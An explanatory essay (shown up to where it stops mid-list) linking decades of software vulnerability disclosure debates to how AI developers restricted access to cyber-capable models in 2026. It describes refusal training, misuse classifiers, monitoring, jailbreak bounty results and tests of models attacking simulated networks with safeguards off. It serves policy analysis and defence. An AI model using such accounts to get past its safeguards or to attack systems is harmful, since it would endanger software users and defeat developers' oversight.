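# What vulnerability disclosure debates teach about releasing cyber-capable AI models

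## Software flaws, cyber-capable models and how access to them has been restricted

A vulnerability, or security flaw, is a mistake in a program that an outsider can use to make a computer do what its owner did not allow. Vulnerability disclosure is the practice of telling other people about such a flaw. Because this information helps both programmers who want to fix the flaw and criminals who want to profit from it, researchers, software companies and governments have argued for about thirty years over who should be told, when, and who decides.

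A similar argument has developed over AI. Some models, called cyber-capable models, can now find software flaws and write working exploits (code or procedures that make use of a flaw) with little human help. Since April 2026, their developers have often given them to selected defenders first, reasoning that the people who repair software should be able to start work before the people who attack it. Whether the developers are right depends largely on what happens to a flaw between the time a programmer introduces it and the time it is removed from the last affected computer.

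### The life of a flaw

OpenBSD is an operating system with a reputation for strong security, used in firewalls and other critical equipment. For 27 years it contained a flaw that let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting to the machine. Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the AI company Anthropic, found it in early 2026, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026).

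A programmer introduced the OpenBSD flaw around 1999 without noticing. The people responsible for a program, called its maintainers, are often unpaid volunteers in open-source projects. They cannot fix a flaw until they learn of it. Security specialists call a flaw that has no fix yet a zero-day, and the period before a fix exists is attackers' first opportunity. Anyone who had found the OpenBSD flaw in 2005 could have crashed machines at will, and administrators would have had no fix to install. Users were protected in those years mainly because few people could find such flaws. Routine testing did not always catch them. Anthropic also described a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, which many other programs use to handle video, in a line of code that automated testing tools had run five million times.

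Whoever finds a flaw has to decide what to do with it. Full disclosure means publishing the details to everyone at once, whether or not a fix exists. Under coordinated disclosure, the finder tells the software's maker first and publishes after a fix or an agreed date. Many finders also set a disclosure deadline, a number of days after which they publish regardless. Some companies run a bug bounty, a standing offer to pay outsiders who report flaws. Others will pay for flaws to use in attacks. If a government agency finds the flaw, officials may hold an equities review to decide whether to disclose it or keep it for spying and attack.

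Anthropic used coordinated disclosure for the OpenBSD flaw. It told the maintainers, they fixed the flaw, and Anthropic then described it publicly. For many other flaws that still had no fix in April, the company published only a cryptographic hash, a short string computed from the full description. Nobody can work back from the string to the flaw, but once the description appears, anyone can check that it produces the same string and so confirm that Anthropic had the details in April.

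While the maintainers work on a fix, the flaw is under embargo, meaning that a limited group knows of it and has agreed to keep it secret. Attackers have a second opportunity in this period, because a member of the group may leak the details or someone else may find the flaw independently, which is called rediscovery. A longer embargo leaves more time for either to happen.

When the maintainers release the fix, a third opening appears, because the fix protects a computer only after somebody has installed it. The time between release and installation is called the patch gap. It can last years for hospital equipment or an old office router, and some machines are never updated. The fix also helps attackers find the flaw, since it shows which part of the program needed changing. From then on the flaw is called an N-day, meaning that it is public or already fixed but still present on systems that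 nobody has updated. Attackers who use N-days don't need to discover new flaws.

Attackers could use a cyber-capable model to find zero-days, rediscover flaws under embargo and write exploits for N-days. Defenders can use one to find the same flaws first and draft fixes, but people still have to check the reports, accept the fixes and install them. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the bottleneck in security has already moved from finding flaws to verifying, disclosing and patching them. The case for giving defenders a head start, a period in which they have a capability that attackers lack, depends on their finishing that slower work in time.

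### How developers opened and closed access in 2026

OpenAI moved first, with fairly mild restrictions that still let customers in general use the model. On 5 February, it put stronger safeguards on its new model GPT-5.3-Codex for all users and began a pilot of trusted access for defenders (OpenAI, *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber*, 2026).

Anthropic went much further on 7 April, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. It restricted access to organisations it had vetted. Through Project Glasswing, it gave the model to eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic later put the total at roughly 50. It committed up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source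 security organisations. Anthropic wrote that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The company expected similar capabilities to soon reach less scrupulous developers or users, and it did not yet have safeguards that could detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs.

A test by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, gave this some support. The institute ran Mythos Preview 10 times on a simulated 32-step attack against a company network. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete every step, which it did in 3 of the 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, against 16 for Anthropic's earlier Claude Opus 4.6. The three complete runs matter more than this modest difference in averages, because a model that stalls halfway leaves the rest of the attack to a human expert. However,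 the network was small and weakly defended, and the institute had planted a way in for models to find.

A week after Glasswing, on 14 April, OpenAI responded with a wider programme. It added tiers to Trusted Access for Cyber, so that users who passed stricter verification got more powerful functions. Those in the highest tier could use GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version with fewer restrictions on sensitive security work. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported that both companies feared misuse, but that Anthropic had picked a few dozen organisations while OpenAI was trying to give its tools to as many defenders as it could verify.

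On 2 June Anthropic extended Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, with the power, water, healthcare and communications sectors better represented than before. Widening access step by step in this way is called staged access. Anthropic estimated that, for most of the partners, a major attack on their code could affect more than 100 million people. It said general release would need safeguards strong enough to stop misuse and precise enough to allow legitimate security work, and that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had built them.

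Seven days later, on 9 June, Anthropic released such a model to the public. The same underlying model went on general sale with safeguards as Claude Fable 5, and went to the Glasswing partners with the cyber safeguards lifted as Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic now judged its safeguards robust enough for general release, but conceded that it had set them to err heavily on the side of caution. It is hard to tell from the two announcements how its judgement changed after 2 June. Most likely, Anthropic made the safeguards stronger but less precise, and accepted that Fable 5 would refuse a good deal of harmless work.

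On 12 June a White House directive barred foreign nationals from using either model, and Anthropic switched both off for all customers, as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reported. Anthropic later restored them. By late August it was widening access to Mythos 5 again, this time through security firms' products and a larger verification programme. ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026) also noted a $35 million fund of usage credits for open-source developers.

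In September, OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra its top rating for cyber capability, "Critical", which none of its models had received before (*Path to Astra*, 2026). A model earns the rating if it can find zero-days and build working exploits for them across many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target given only a general goal. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for known flaws. OpenAI suspected that some of the answers had leaked into the training data, so it built a new test from 20 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra again did far better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also discovered and used two zero-days that weren't part of the test. OpenAI delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards, then opened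 the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers first.

Two more OpenAI models followed in November. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* introduced the specialised model of that name on the 5th. The other, GPT-6.2 Astra, is a general model with the same "Critical" rating.

### What restriction consists of

Glasswing began with a list of named members. OpenAI and Anthropic have since moved most of their vetting to standing programmes that anyone eligible can apply to. OpenAI's programme is now called Daybreak. Anthropic reorganised its programme in October and moved the Glasswing members into the top tier.

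| Tier | Who can hold it | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Standard | Any customer | Secure coding, code review and patching under full safeguards |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Approved individuals, companies and governments | Fewer refusals on earlier models such as GPT-6 Sol; full safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Approved organisations only | Fewer refusals on GPT-6.2 Astra; GPT-6 Cyber after a separate approval |
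| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Incident response, malware analysis, validation of reported flaws |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Authorised break-in tests and exploit development |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Authorised attack tests on systems such as power grids, and research into the most severe techniques |

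The terms for GPT-6.2 Astra show how fine the gradations of access have become. Anyone with a suitable account can use the model with standard safeguards, and Daybreak Blue users get nothing more. An organisation that wants fewer refusals needs Red approval and must also switch Daybreak on for the particular request. OpenAI does not take individual applications for Red, a purchase does not guarantee approval, and customers may not pass the access on to clients. OpenAI has been stricter about Blue access than it first intended. In September it planned to extend Astra's advanced cyber functions through Daybreak Blue. By late November, Blue users could get them for GPT-6 Astra only inside an organisation with Red approval, and could not get them for GPT-6.2 Astra at all.

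Anthropic's lowest access tier, Defense Access, has become easier to get. An independent researcher or bug bounty hunter can apply with a passport and, if asked, a live selfie, and the company aims to answer within two days. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* includes Mythos-class models, up to Mythos 5.2, in every tier, whereas in April about 50 organisations could use a model of that class. The higher tiers have much stricter requirements. A company's in-house attack-testing team must show evidence of a security programme and of its members' skill, and must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Anthropic reviews applications for Specialized Access together with the US government.

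Besides checking users' identities, developers limit what users can get the model to do, first by training it to refuse forbidden requests. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick the model into giving forbidden cyber assistance, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one attempt in twelve still got past this safeguard, so developers do not rely on it alone.

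Classifiers, a further layer of protection, are separate AI systems that watch the exchange and step in when they detect likely misuse. When Fable 5 launched, a request that set off its classifiers went to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, and the user was notified. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. With the classifiers running, Fable 5 made no progress on the company's tests of offensive cyber tasks, though nobody in those tests was trying to get around the classifiers. In a bug bounty lasting more than 1,000 hours, outsiders did try, and found no universal jailbreak, meaning a general method of defeating the safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute made some progress towards one in a brief trial. Anthropic thinks that preventing universal jailbreaks entirely is probably impossible, and aims to make them slow and costly enough that it can catch people using them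 before they operate at scale.

A developer can also allow a request and review it afterwards. This requires records, and Anthropic keeps all traffic on its Mythos-class models for 30 days, with some exemptions. Such monitoring does not obstruct honest users, but it may come too late to stop the first misuse. Developers therefore balance blocking and monitoring differently from tier to tier. They block more requests from strangers and fewer from vetted penetration testers, whose daily work looks much like an attack. With the testers, they rely more on knowing who the user is and being able to read the records. OpenAI likewise has its models refuse a broader range of requests from accounts it considers risky.

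All of these methods work only when the model runs on computers the developer controls, so they do not restrict the use of an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download and run.

### The capability behind the safeguards

The UK AI Security Institute has since measured the capabilities that these restrictions withhold. After Mythos Preview completed the institute's earlier test network, the institute spent five months building a harder one, Zero Energy, with stronger security controls and no planted route in. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AI Security Institute, 2026), published on 1 December, reports that both models got through it in every completed run without human help. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, and Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gave its median time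 as 15.4 hours and its median cost as $168. GPT-6 Astra needed 42.6 hours and $429.

The institute ran these tests with the cyber safeguards off. The figures therefore describe what an attacker could do after defeating the safeguards or stealing the model, and what everyone could do if a developer released it without any. OpenAI launched the product itself with tighter safeguards and extra vetting, so the figures do not describe what its customers can do. The simulation was also easier than attacking a real company. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) pointed out that no security team was watching the network, and that a setup error gave the models more initial access than the institute had intended, as if an intruder already had a foothold. The runs are thus better evidence about moving through a hardened network than about breaking into one from outside, and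 they do not show whether the models could have avoided detection. Even so, the best model in April succeeded against a weakly defended network three times in ten, and by November, for less than the price of a mid-range phone, a hardened network was compromised in every run.

People disagree about who should be able to use cyber-capable models, how soon after they are built, and whether their developers should decide. Some would give vetted defenders restricted access first, some would release the models widely, and others would leave the decision to public rules or government review.

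## Full disclosure, coordinated disclosure and deadlines

Security researchers have had a similar argument over single flaws. In the 1980s most people who found flaws kept quiet, and in the 1990s many published everything. Most of the field has since settled on coordinated disclosure, often with a deadline for the vendor (the company that makes the software). Project Zero, a Google team that hunts for flaws in widely used software, has usually given vendors about 90 days. In November 2026 both Project Zero and Anthropic announced much shorter deadlines, because AI has made reported flaws less likely to stay secret.

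### How publication became normal

In 1988, after a self-spreading program disrupted much of the early internet, the Computer Emergency Response Team (later known as CERT/CC) opened at Carnegie Mellon University as a clearing house for security problems. People who found a flaw sent it to the team, which checked the report, alerted the vendor and published the details once a fix was available.

The weakness of this arrangement, as Schneier (2001) pointed out in his security newsletter *Crypto-Gram*, was that a vendor could delay publication indefinitely by never producing a fix. Keeping the flaw secret was easier than repairing it. Some vendors threatened researchers who wanted to publish, or ran smear campaigns against those who had, and many flaws went unfixed for years.

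Frustrated researchers began to publish without waiting for vendors. Many used Bugtraq, a mailing list that started in 1993, and some posted working demonstration code along with the description. Journalists picked up the reports, and vendors who had ignored private letters hurried to fix flaws that their customers could now read about, but attackers also read the list.

Culp, who managed Microsoft's Security Response Center, made the case against publication in *It's Time to End Information Anarchy* (2001). Computer worms, programs that spread from machine to machine by themselves, had caused billions of dollars of damage over the previous year, and Culp blamed the security community for helping the people who wrote them. By "information anarchy" he meant publishing step-by-step instructions for exploiting a flaw without regard to who would use them. As evidence, he noted that researchers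 had published such instructions for the flaws behind all five worms he named, and that some of the worms reused the published code, including the file names.

Culp also disputed the benefits that supporters of publication claimed. Administrators, he wrote, don't need to know how a flaw works to install a fix, any more than a person needs to know how to cause a headache before taking an aspirin. He argued that publication hadn't frightened users into protecting themselves either. Vendors had released fixes as much as a year before the worms struck, but few people had installed them. He also warned that vendors would become less open if openness about flaws always led to attacks. He wanted finders to work privately with the vendor and, when the fix was ready, to announce which products had the flaw, how much damage it could do and how users could protect themselves.

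eWeek's *Killing the Messenger* responded to the essay by accusing Microsoft of blaming others for its own mistakes. Schneier's reply, a month after the essay, was more useful because it gave both sides a common measure. He asked readers to picture a graph of a flaw's danger over time. The danger rises as more people learn of the flaw, jumps when somebody writes an easy tool for exploiting it, and falls, though never to zero, after the vendor releases a fix. Schneier called the area under this curve the window of exposure. Both sides hope to reduce that area, either by keeping the curve low through secrecy or by shortening it through publication.

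Schneier thought publication had worked better than secrecy. Secrecy protects users only if the researcher is the first to find the flaw, and attackers had sometimes known of flaws for months or years before the vendor did. He also defended publishing details and demonstration code, because vendors, Microsoft among them, tended to dismiss vague reports as unreal and detailed reports without code as theoretical. Culp had not addressed this problem. Without the code, outsiders also had no way to check that a fix worked.

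Schneier and Culp agreed on more than their tone suggests. Schneier accepted that distributing easy-to-use exploits was irresponsible and possibly criminal. He opposed publishing hard-to-fix flaws in critical systems such as air traffic control, and he believed in giving vendors advance notice. They still disagreed about vendors who do nothing. Culp described good practice from the private report to the finished fix, but he did not discuss what a finder should do if no fix arrives. Schneier wanted the finder to set a publication date a few weeks away and keep to it.

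CERT/CC had by then moved towards Schneier's position and was giving vendors 45 days before disclosing a vulnerability publicly. It also told paying subscribers immediately, and Schneier was uneasy that this created a group of insiders. Private notice to vendors became the norm in the following years. ISO/IEC 29147, an international standard first issued in 2014, gives vendors guidance on receiving reports and publishing advisories but sets no universal deadline. Google set up Project Zero that same year, and the team adopted a 90-day deadline for every vendor, including Google.

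### Why a vendor patches late, and what a deadline changes

Economics has a standard explanation for the vendor behavior Schneier complains about. A vendor bears the whole burden of a quick fix, in overtime, delayed products and hurried testing. But when attackers exploit the flaw, most of the damage falls on the vendor's customers and on other people connected to them. The vendor suffers only through lost sales and a worse reputation. It therefore has reason to delay a fix longer than would be best for society as a whole, even if its managers are competent and well informed.

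*Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) models a public body, such as CERT/CC, that chooses how long to keep a flaw secret, and a vendor that knows this period and chooses when to release a fix. The paper concludes that neither permanent secrecy nor instant publication gives the best result. It also finds that the vendor typically releases the fix later than is best for society, and that the public body can speed up the release by shortening the secret period.

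A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose fixing a flaw in *d* days costs the vendor $9 million divided by *d*, so a 90-day fix costs $100,000 and a 30-day fix costs $300,000. While the flaw is secret and unfixed, users lose an average of $10,000 a day because some attackers find it on their own. If the flaw becomes public before the fix, users lose $250,000 a day. The vendor bears one ninth of its users' losses.

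On day 30, waiting one more day to release the fix saves about $10,000 in repair costs. This equals what users lose in a day, so day 30 is the best release date for society. But the vendor bears only about $1,100 of that daily loss, so it waits until day 90, when the saving from another day's delay has shrunk to $1,100.

Now suppose the finder will publish on day 30. Each day of delay after that costs the vendor one ninth of $250,000, or about $27,800, and saves it only $10,000, so the vendor releases the fix on day 30. A deadline can also be too short. If the finder will publish on day 14, repairing the flaw in time is so expensive that the vendor still finds it cheaper to be late. It releases the fix on day 18, leaving users exposed to a publicly known flaw for four days.

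| Deadline | Fix released | Cost of the fix | Users' losses | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Day 90 | $100,000 | $900,000 | $1,000,000 |
| 30 days | Day 30 | $300,000 | $300,000 | $600,000 |
| 14 days | Day 18 | $500,000 | $1,140,000 | $1,640,000 |

In this example, a badly chosen deadline is worse than none. The example leaves out the patch gap and the quality of the fix. Arora, Telang and Xu extended their model to cover quality and found that a longer secret period does not always produce a more careful repair.

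A deadline works only if the vendor believes the finder will enforce it. If the deadline passes without a fix, publication will hurt users, and a finder who cares about them will be tempted to extend it. A vendor who expects an extension has no reason to hurry. Finders can address this by committing in advance to one rule for all vendors and by making exceptions rare and public. According to Project Zero's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, the team has granted five exceptions in 12 years and records each one publicly. The team also lists the vendor, product and report date of every flaw soon after reporting it, so outsiders can track the deadline.

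### What happened to vendors and attackers after publication

Economists have tested parts of this account. In a 2010 study, Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang combined records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, the company that hosted Bugtraq, to examine how quickly vendors release fixes. They estimated that publishing an unpatched flaw made its vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a fix at any given moment. Vendors moved faster on severe flaws and slower on flaws that CERT/CC had not disclosed. Open-source vendors released fixes faster than closed-source ones.

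This is good evidence for Schneier's claim that publicity puts pressure on vendors, though finders did not choose at random which flaws to publish. It is less direct evidence for deadlines, which are meant to make vendors fix flaws before publication because they expect it. The headline figure measures the effect of publication after it has happened.

Researchers have also found some support for Culp's worry about attackers. Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, used 14 honeypots, decoy computers with no legitimate users, so they could treat incoming traffic as suspicious. They picked 328 flaws at random from a public database and counted the attempts to exploit each one during nine periods between November 2002 and December 2003.

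In a simple before-and-after comparison, publishing a flaw added 0.74 attacks per day relative to flaws that stayed secret. The increase was only 0.11 attacks per computer per day in a regression that controlled for lasting differences between flaws and for changes over time. The two methods also gave opposite results on whether a fix for an already public flaw lowered or raised the number of attacks. The results probably vary partly because attackers tried only 44 of the 328 flaws. Publication increased attacks under both methods, but the size of the effect is very uncertain, and the honeypots recorded attempts, not damage.

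*Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (Mitra and Ransbotham, 2015), a later study with far more data, compared flaws that finders had disclosed to everyone with flaws that they had first disclosed only to vendors or security firms. According to the pair's article for LSE Business Review, the data were 2.4 billion alerts from intrusion detection systems, which watch a network for signs of attack, at 960 firms. After full disclosure, attacks began sooner, spread faster and reached more of the firms, but they also stopped sooner, and the total number was about the same. Because attackers drop a method that no longer works, Mitra and Ransbotham infer from the earlier end that defenders had put protections in place faster.

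If one counts attacks on Schneier's graph, full disclosure made the curve taller and narrower but left the area under it roughly unchanged. Counting harm might give a different answer, because an organisation that can respond in a day gains from early notice, while one that takes months gets the early attacks without much of the benefit. Mitra and Ransbotham declined to conclude that either method was better. They also found that full disclosure had a larger effect on attacks when finders were reporting many flaws, possibly because attackers take advantage of defenders who are already busy. This finding is relevant in 2026 because AI models have greatly increased the number of reports.

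### The deadlines announced in November 2026

Starting in 2021, Project Zero followed a rule it called "90 + 30". A vendor had up to 90 days to produce a fix, and if it met that deadline, Project Zero waited another 30 days before publishing the details so that users could install the fix. On 13 November 2026, Silvanovich announced a replacement called "Full X" in *Policy and Disclosure* (2026). Under the new rule, Project Zero publishes the details X days after the report, regardless of whether or when a fix appears. X is currently 90 and falls to 60 on 2 February 2027 and to 30 on 3 January 2028.

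With a 90-day deadline, the new rule is stricter for some vendors and more lenient for others. Under the old rule, a vendor that released its fix on day 47 could expect publication on day 77, and a vendor that released it on day 90 could expect publication on day 120. Both now face publication on day 90. The time users need to install the fix now counts toward the deadline, so a vendor that wants to give them two weeks under "Full 30" must release the fix by day 16.

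Silvanovich gave two reasons for dropping the extra 30 days. The first is that attackers can now use AI to work out a flaw from its fix so quickly that withholding the description does little to protect users and may give them a false sense of secrecy. The second is that Project Zero now finds several flaws a week in products where it once found a few a year, so it can no longer negotiate with vendors over whether each fix is complete or whether a grace period applies. A fixed date avoids those negotiations, and both sides can automate how they handle it.

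The deadline is shorter because AI has made rediscovery during the embargo more likely. *Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* also links the case for disclosure to how easily attackers can find flaws. In its model, a game between vendors, users and a hacker, releasing an update also discloses the flaw to the hacker. Disclosure can be the best policy only when the hacker can search for zero-days with little effort. If searching is hard, the update may reveal a flaw he would not otherwise have found. Cyber-capable AI models make searching easier, which weakens the argument for withholding disclosure.

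Before setting the schedule, Project Zero consulted the vendors to which it reports most often. They objected that cutting the deadline immediately would expose unfixed flaws to attackers while vendors were still improving their procedures. They also feared that a very short deadline would lead engineers to fix the flaws Project Zero reported before more serious ones from finders who set no such deadline. Some vendors might also be unable to meet the deadline and stop trying.

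Silvanovich's answer was the gradual timetable. She accepted that delaying disclosure still has some benefit in the short term, and described the new dates as challenging but realistic. The earlier example of an invented vendor shows why a gradual cut makes sense. If rediscovery made secrecy four times as costly for users, at $40,000 a day, the best date for society would move from day 30 to day 15, but no deadline would make this vendor release a fix before day 18. If AI tools also cut the cost of fast repairs by three quarters, the vendor would meet any deadline of nine days or more. Finders can therefore usefully shorten deadlines only about as fast as vendors speed up their repairs, which is roughly what Project Zero is betting on.

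The timetable does less to address the worry about distorted priorities. Silvanovich hopes that vendors will eventually fix all reported flaws quickly, but until they do, engineers will have to choose which to fix first. She argued that severity is a poor guide to disclosure because it does not affect how likely attackers are to find a flaw. She is right about the likelihood, but the expected harm also depends on how much damage the flaw would do, so an overstretched team has good reason to start with the most damaging ones. Her argument is stronger for Project Zero's own reports, which all concern serious flaws.

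Three days later, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) set deadlines by severity, cutting the limit from 90 days to 30 for high- and critical-severity flaws and to 45 for all others. The new limits apply to reports that the company sends from 1 January 2027, and reports already open on that date keep their old deadlines. Anthropic said it made the change because it is seeing more rediscovery and because AI models can now help write fixes. These two reasons correspond to the two changes in the example.

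| Rule | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Project Zero, publication | Up to 90 days for a fix, then 30 for rollout | 90 days now, 60 from 2 February 2027, 30 from 3 January 2028 |
| Anthropic, high or critical severity | 90 days | 30 days |
| Anthropic, other flaws | 90 days | 45 days |
| Anthropic, full technical details | 45 days after a fix | 30 days after a fix |
| Anthropic, silent maintainer | Outside coordinator after 30 days | Outside coordinator after 15 days |

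If a flaw cannot be fixed in a month because the software is hard to update, as in critical infrastructure, or because the fix requires a change to a technical standard, Anthropic will agree a timetable with the vendor. The new deadlines also do not cover flaws that AI has found and no human has reviewed, such as those from OSS Scanner, Anthropic's free scanning service for open-source projects. *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (Zorz, 2026) notes that Anthropic did not say which deadline applies to those flaws. This omission could matter a good deal if unreviewed findings come to outnumber the rest.

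After a fix is released, Anthropic still withholds the full details for 30 days, while Project Zero has concluded that such a delay no longer matters much. If Project Zero is right about how quickly attackers can study a fix, the delay will mostly stop less capable attackers, along with honest researchers who want to check the repair. It may still help protect a hospital that needs three weeks to install an update, since not every attacker has a strong model.

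Anthropic has also had trouble keeping to its existing 90-day deadline. It acknowledged that it had not published some high- and critical-severity flaws more than 90 days after reporting them. It is giving the maintainers another 30 days, after which it will publish. It may have had good reasons to wait in each case, particularly where the maintainers are volunteers. But maintainers who have seen Anthropic miss a 90-day deadline may not take a 30-day one seriously, and Anthropic will probably have to publish some unfixed flaws before they do.

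Some vendors doubt that disclosure should speed up to match the models. In *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse*, written for the open-source software company Red Hat, Fox (2026) argued that however fast AI finds flaws and creates exploits, disclosure still needs a human process based on trust. Anthropic partly agrees. It promises to include guidance with each report, along with a fix or temporary protection where possible, and to agree on a manageable pace with a project before sending it a large batch of reports. For a small project, that help may matter more than the deadline, because a volunteer with no spare hours cannot respond to pressure.

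### The terms on which secrecy survived

Full disclosure only partly won the argument. Even Schneier, its best-known defender in 2001, wanted vendors to have advance notice, and Project Zero still gives it. Researchers came to accept secrecy when it gave somebody time to build a fix. But they would no longer keep a flaw secret as a favour to the vendor, or let the vendor prolong the secrecy by doing nothing, as the early CERT/CC system had in practice.

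The disclosure date matters because it lets a finder keep a flaw secret without trusting the vendor's good intentions. The secrecy ends on that date even if the vendor has wasted the time. Exceptions mostly follow the same principle. Project Zero waited longer over Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in the design of computer processors, because a normal deadline would have passed before the industry could protect its users.

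How long a flaw should stay secret has always depended on how likely attackers are to find it themselves, and the researchers who chose 90 days expected attackers to need months. In 2001 Schneier was asking for a few weeks and CERT/CC was allowing 45 days, so the limits for 2027 and 2028 are less new than they look. Project Zero and Anthropic both allow seven days for a flaw that attackers are already using.

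## The case for giving defenders restricted access first

Supporters of restricted access apply the reasoning behind coordinated disclosure to thousands of flaws at once. They argue that attackers will soon have models that can find these flaws, so defenders should get such a model first and fix as many as they can in the meantime. Private vulnerability reports already give maintainers time to fix a flaw before it becomes public. The PHP Foundation's *A guide for PHP project maintainers* (2026) tells volunteers who have just received such a report that it is "a head start" and not a breach.

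### The argument and its premises

The idea of giving defenders access first predates the models. In *Asymmetry by Design*, a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), Ee, Covino and colleagues (2025) proposed "differential access", or shaping who can use AI's cyber capabilities so that defenders gain an advantage over attackers. IAPS recommended open access and active promotion for lower-risk capabilities, and controlled distribution that puts certain defenders first for medium-risk ones. IAPS's *Policy Actions for Enabling Cyber Defense Through Differential Access* argues for limiting access to high-risk capabilities that could threaten national security.

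The 2025 report also suggested small coalitions between AI developers and "keystone defenders", organisations central to the software supply chain. It gave Apple, CrowdStrike and the Linux Foundation as examples, and all three became Glasswing partners, as Ee and Kraprayoon pointed out in *Beyond Glasswing* (2026).

OpenAI calls the interval before attackers catch up the "defender's window". In its October 2026 policy blueprint, *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the company urged governments and AI developers to give defenders advanced AI while the window lasts. Anthropic, OpenAI and outside analysts have each argued parts of the case. The combined case has five premises, and evidence can help test each one.

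| Step | Question that tests it |
|---|---|
| Premise 1: Attackers will get comparable models soon, but not at once. | How long does the head start last? |
| Premise 2: Until then, restriction keeps the model, and the flaws it finds, away from attackers. | Can a restricted circle keep a secret? |
| Premise 3: Defenders can use the time to repair the flaws that attackers would have found. | Do defenders turn early access into installed patches, and who pays for the work? |
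| Premise 4: Releasing a fix protects more users than it endangers. | How quickly do attackers exploit a published fix? |
| Premise 5: Defenders outside the circle lose less by waiting than the public gains. | Would wide release protect more people? |
| Conclusion: Developers should give the model to vetted defenders first and widen access later. | Should developers choose the defenders, or should public bodies? |

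The record of vulnerability disclosure can help with these questions only if releasing a model is enough like disclosing a flaw.

Premise 1 is the reason not to simply lock the model away. Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy*, an analysis from spring 2026, predicted that OpenAI and Google would develop capabilities similar to those of Mythos Preview. It also said Chinese companies had repeatedly matched American models within months, partly through distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one). If so, a developer that withheld its model from everyone would leave the world's software just as vulnerable when attackers gained similar capabilities.

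Releasing the model to everyone on the first day favors attackers, because they can act faster than defenders. An intruder needs one working exploit, while a defender has to get a tested fix onto every affected machine. Until recently, attackers were slow too, because writing an exploit took an expert a long time. According to Just Security, only 5 to 6 percent of known flaws had ever been exploited. Ee and Kraprayoon think the scarcity of skilled attackers has protected hospitals, utilities and ports that invest too little in security, and that cheap AI attacks could quickly end that protection.

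Premise 3 is more plausible for software than for many other dangers. According to Just Security, people can use AI-enabled discovery of flaws almost as readily for patching as for hacking, and other dangerous capabilities may need a different response. But the premise also assumes that attackers' future models will find mostly the same flaws that defenders' models find now. Although such rediscovery is a danger during an embargo on a single flaw, a head start is useful only if it would happen, because removing a flaw that no attacker would ever have found protects nobody.

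### What a head start is worth

Suppose a model can find 100 serious flaws in a widely used program, and defenders repair them and get the fixes installed at a steady pace. Each month that a flaw stays open while attackers have a comparable model counts as one flaw-month of exposure. This measure is a version of Schneier's window of exposure, and the numbers in the example are invented.

| Fixes installed per month | Head start | Flaws left when attackers catch up | Exposure in flaw-months |
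|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | None | 100 | 500 |
| 10 | 3 months | 70 | 245 |
| 10 | 8 months | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | None | 100 | 2,500 |
| 2 | 8 months | 84 | 1,764 |

An eight-month head start removes 96% of the exposure if defenders fix ten flaws a month, but only 29% if they fix two. The remaining exposure is proportional to the square of the share of flaws left, because there are fewer flaws and defenders clear them sooner. Speeding up repairs can therefore matter as much as lengthening the head start. The example assumes that defenders work at the same pace whether or not access is restricted, which favours restriction, because a widely released model might put many more of them to work.

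Ee and Kraprayoon reach a similar conclusion by comparing restricted access to a pandemic lockdown. Restricted access creates what some researchers call an adaptation buffer, a period between the first demonstration of a dangerous capability and its wide availability. China's lockdowns held back Covid-19 for two years, but its vaccines were less potent than Western ones and many vulnerable old people were unvaccinated, so a wave of deaths followed when the restrictions ended. Ee and Kraprayoon fear that software defenders could waste their buffer in the same way.

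They therefore want governments to do much more than approve a list of users. Officials would first choose which defenders to help, either those with the widest reach, such as cloud providers, or those whose failure would do the most damage, such as water and power companies. They would then pay for people to turn the models into tools that a hospital or utility can run, and send engineers to help install them. Ee and Kraprayoon point to the American programme UPGRADE, which is spending more than $40 million on automated tools for finding and patching flaws in hospitals.

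### OpenAI's five-stage plan for critical flaws

OpenAI has also applied the head-start argument to single flaws. In OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, published on 21 October 2026, the company described a two-month effort with maintainers and security firms to deal with critical flaws in PHP, and it proposed a general procedure based on that work. The procedure is for flaws that affect many products at once. It has five stages, as Zorz reported in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (2026):

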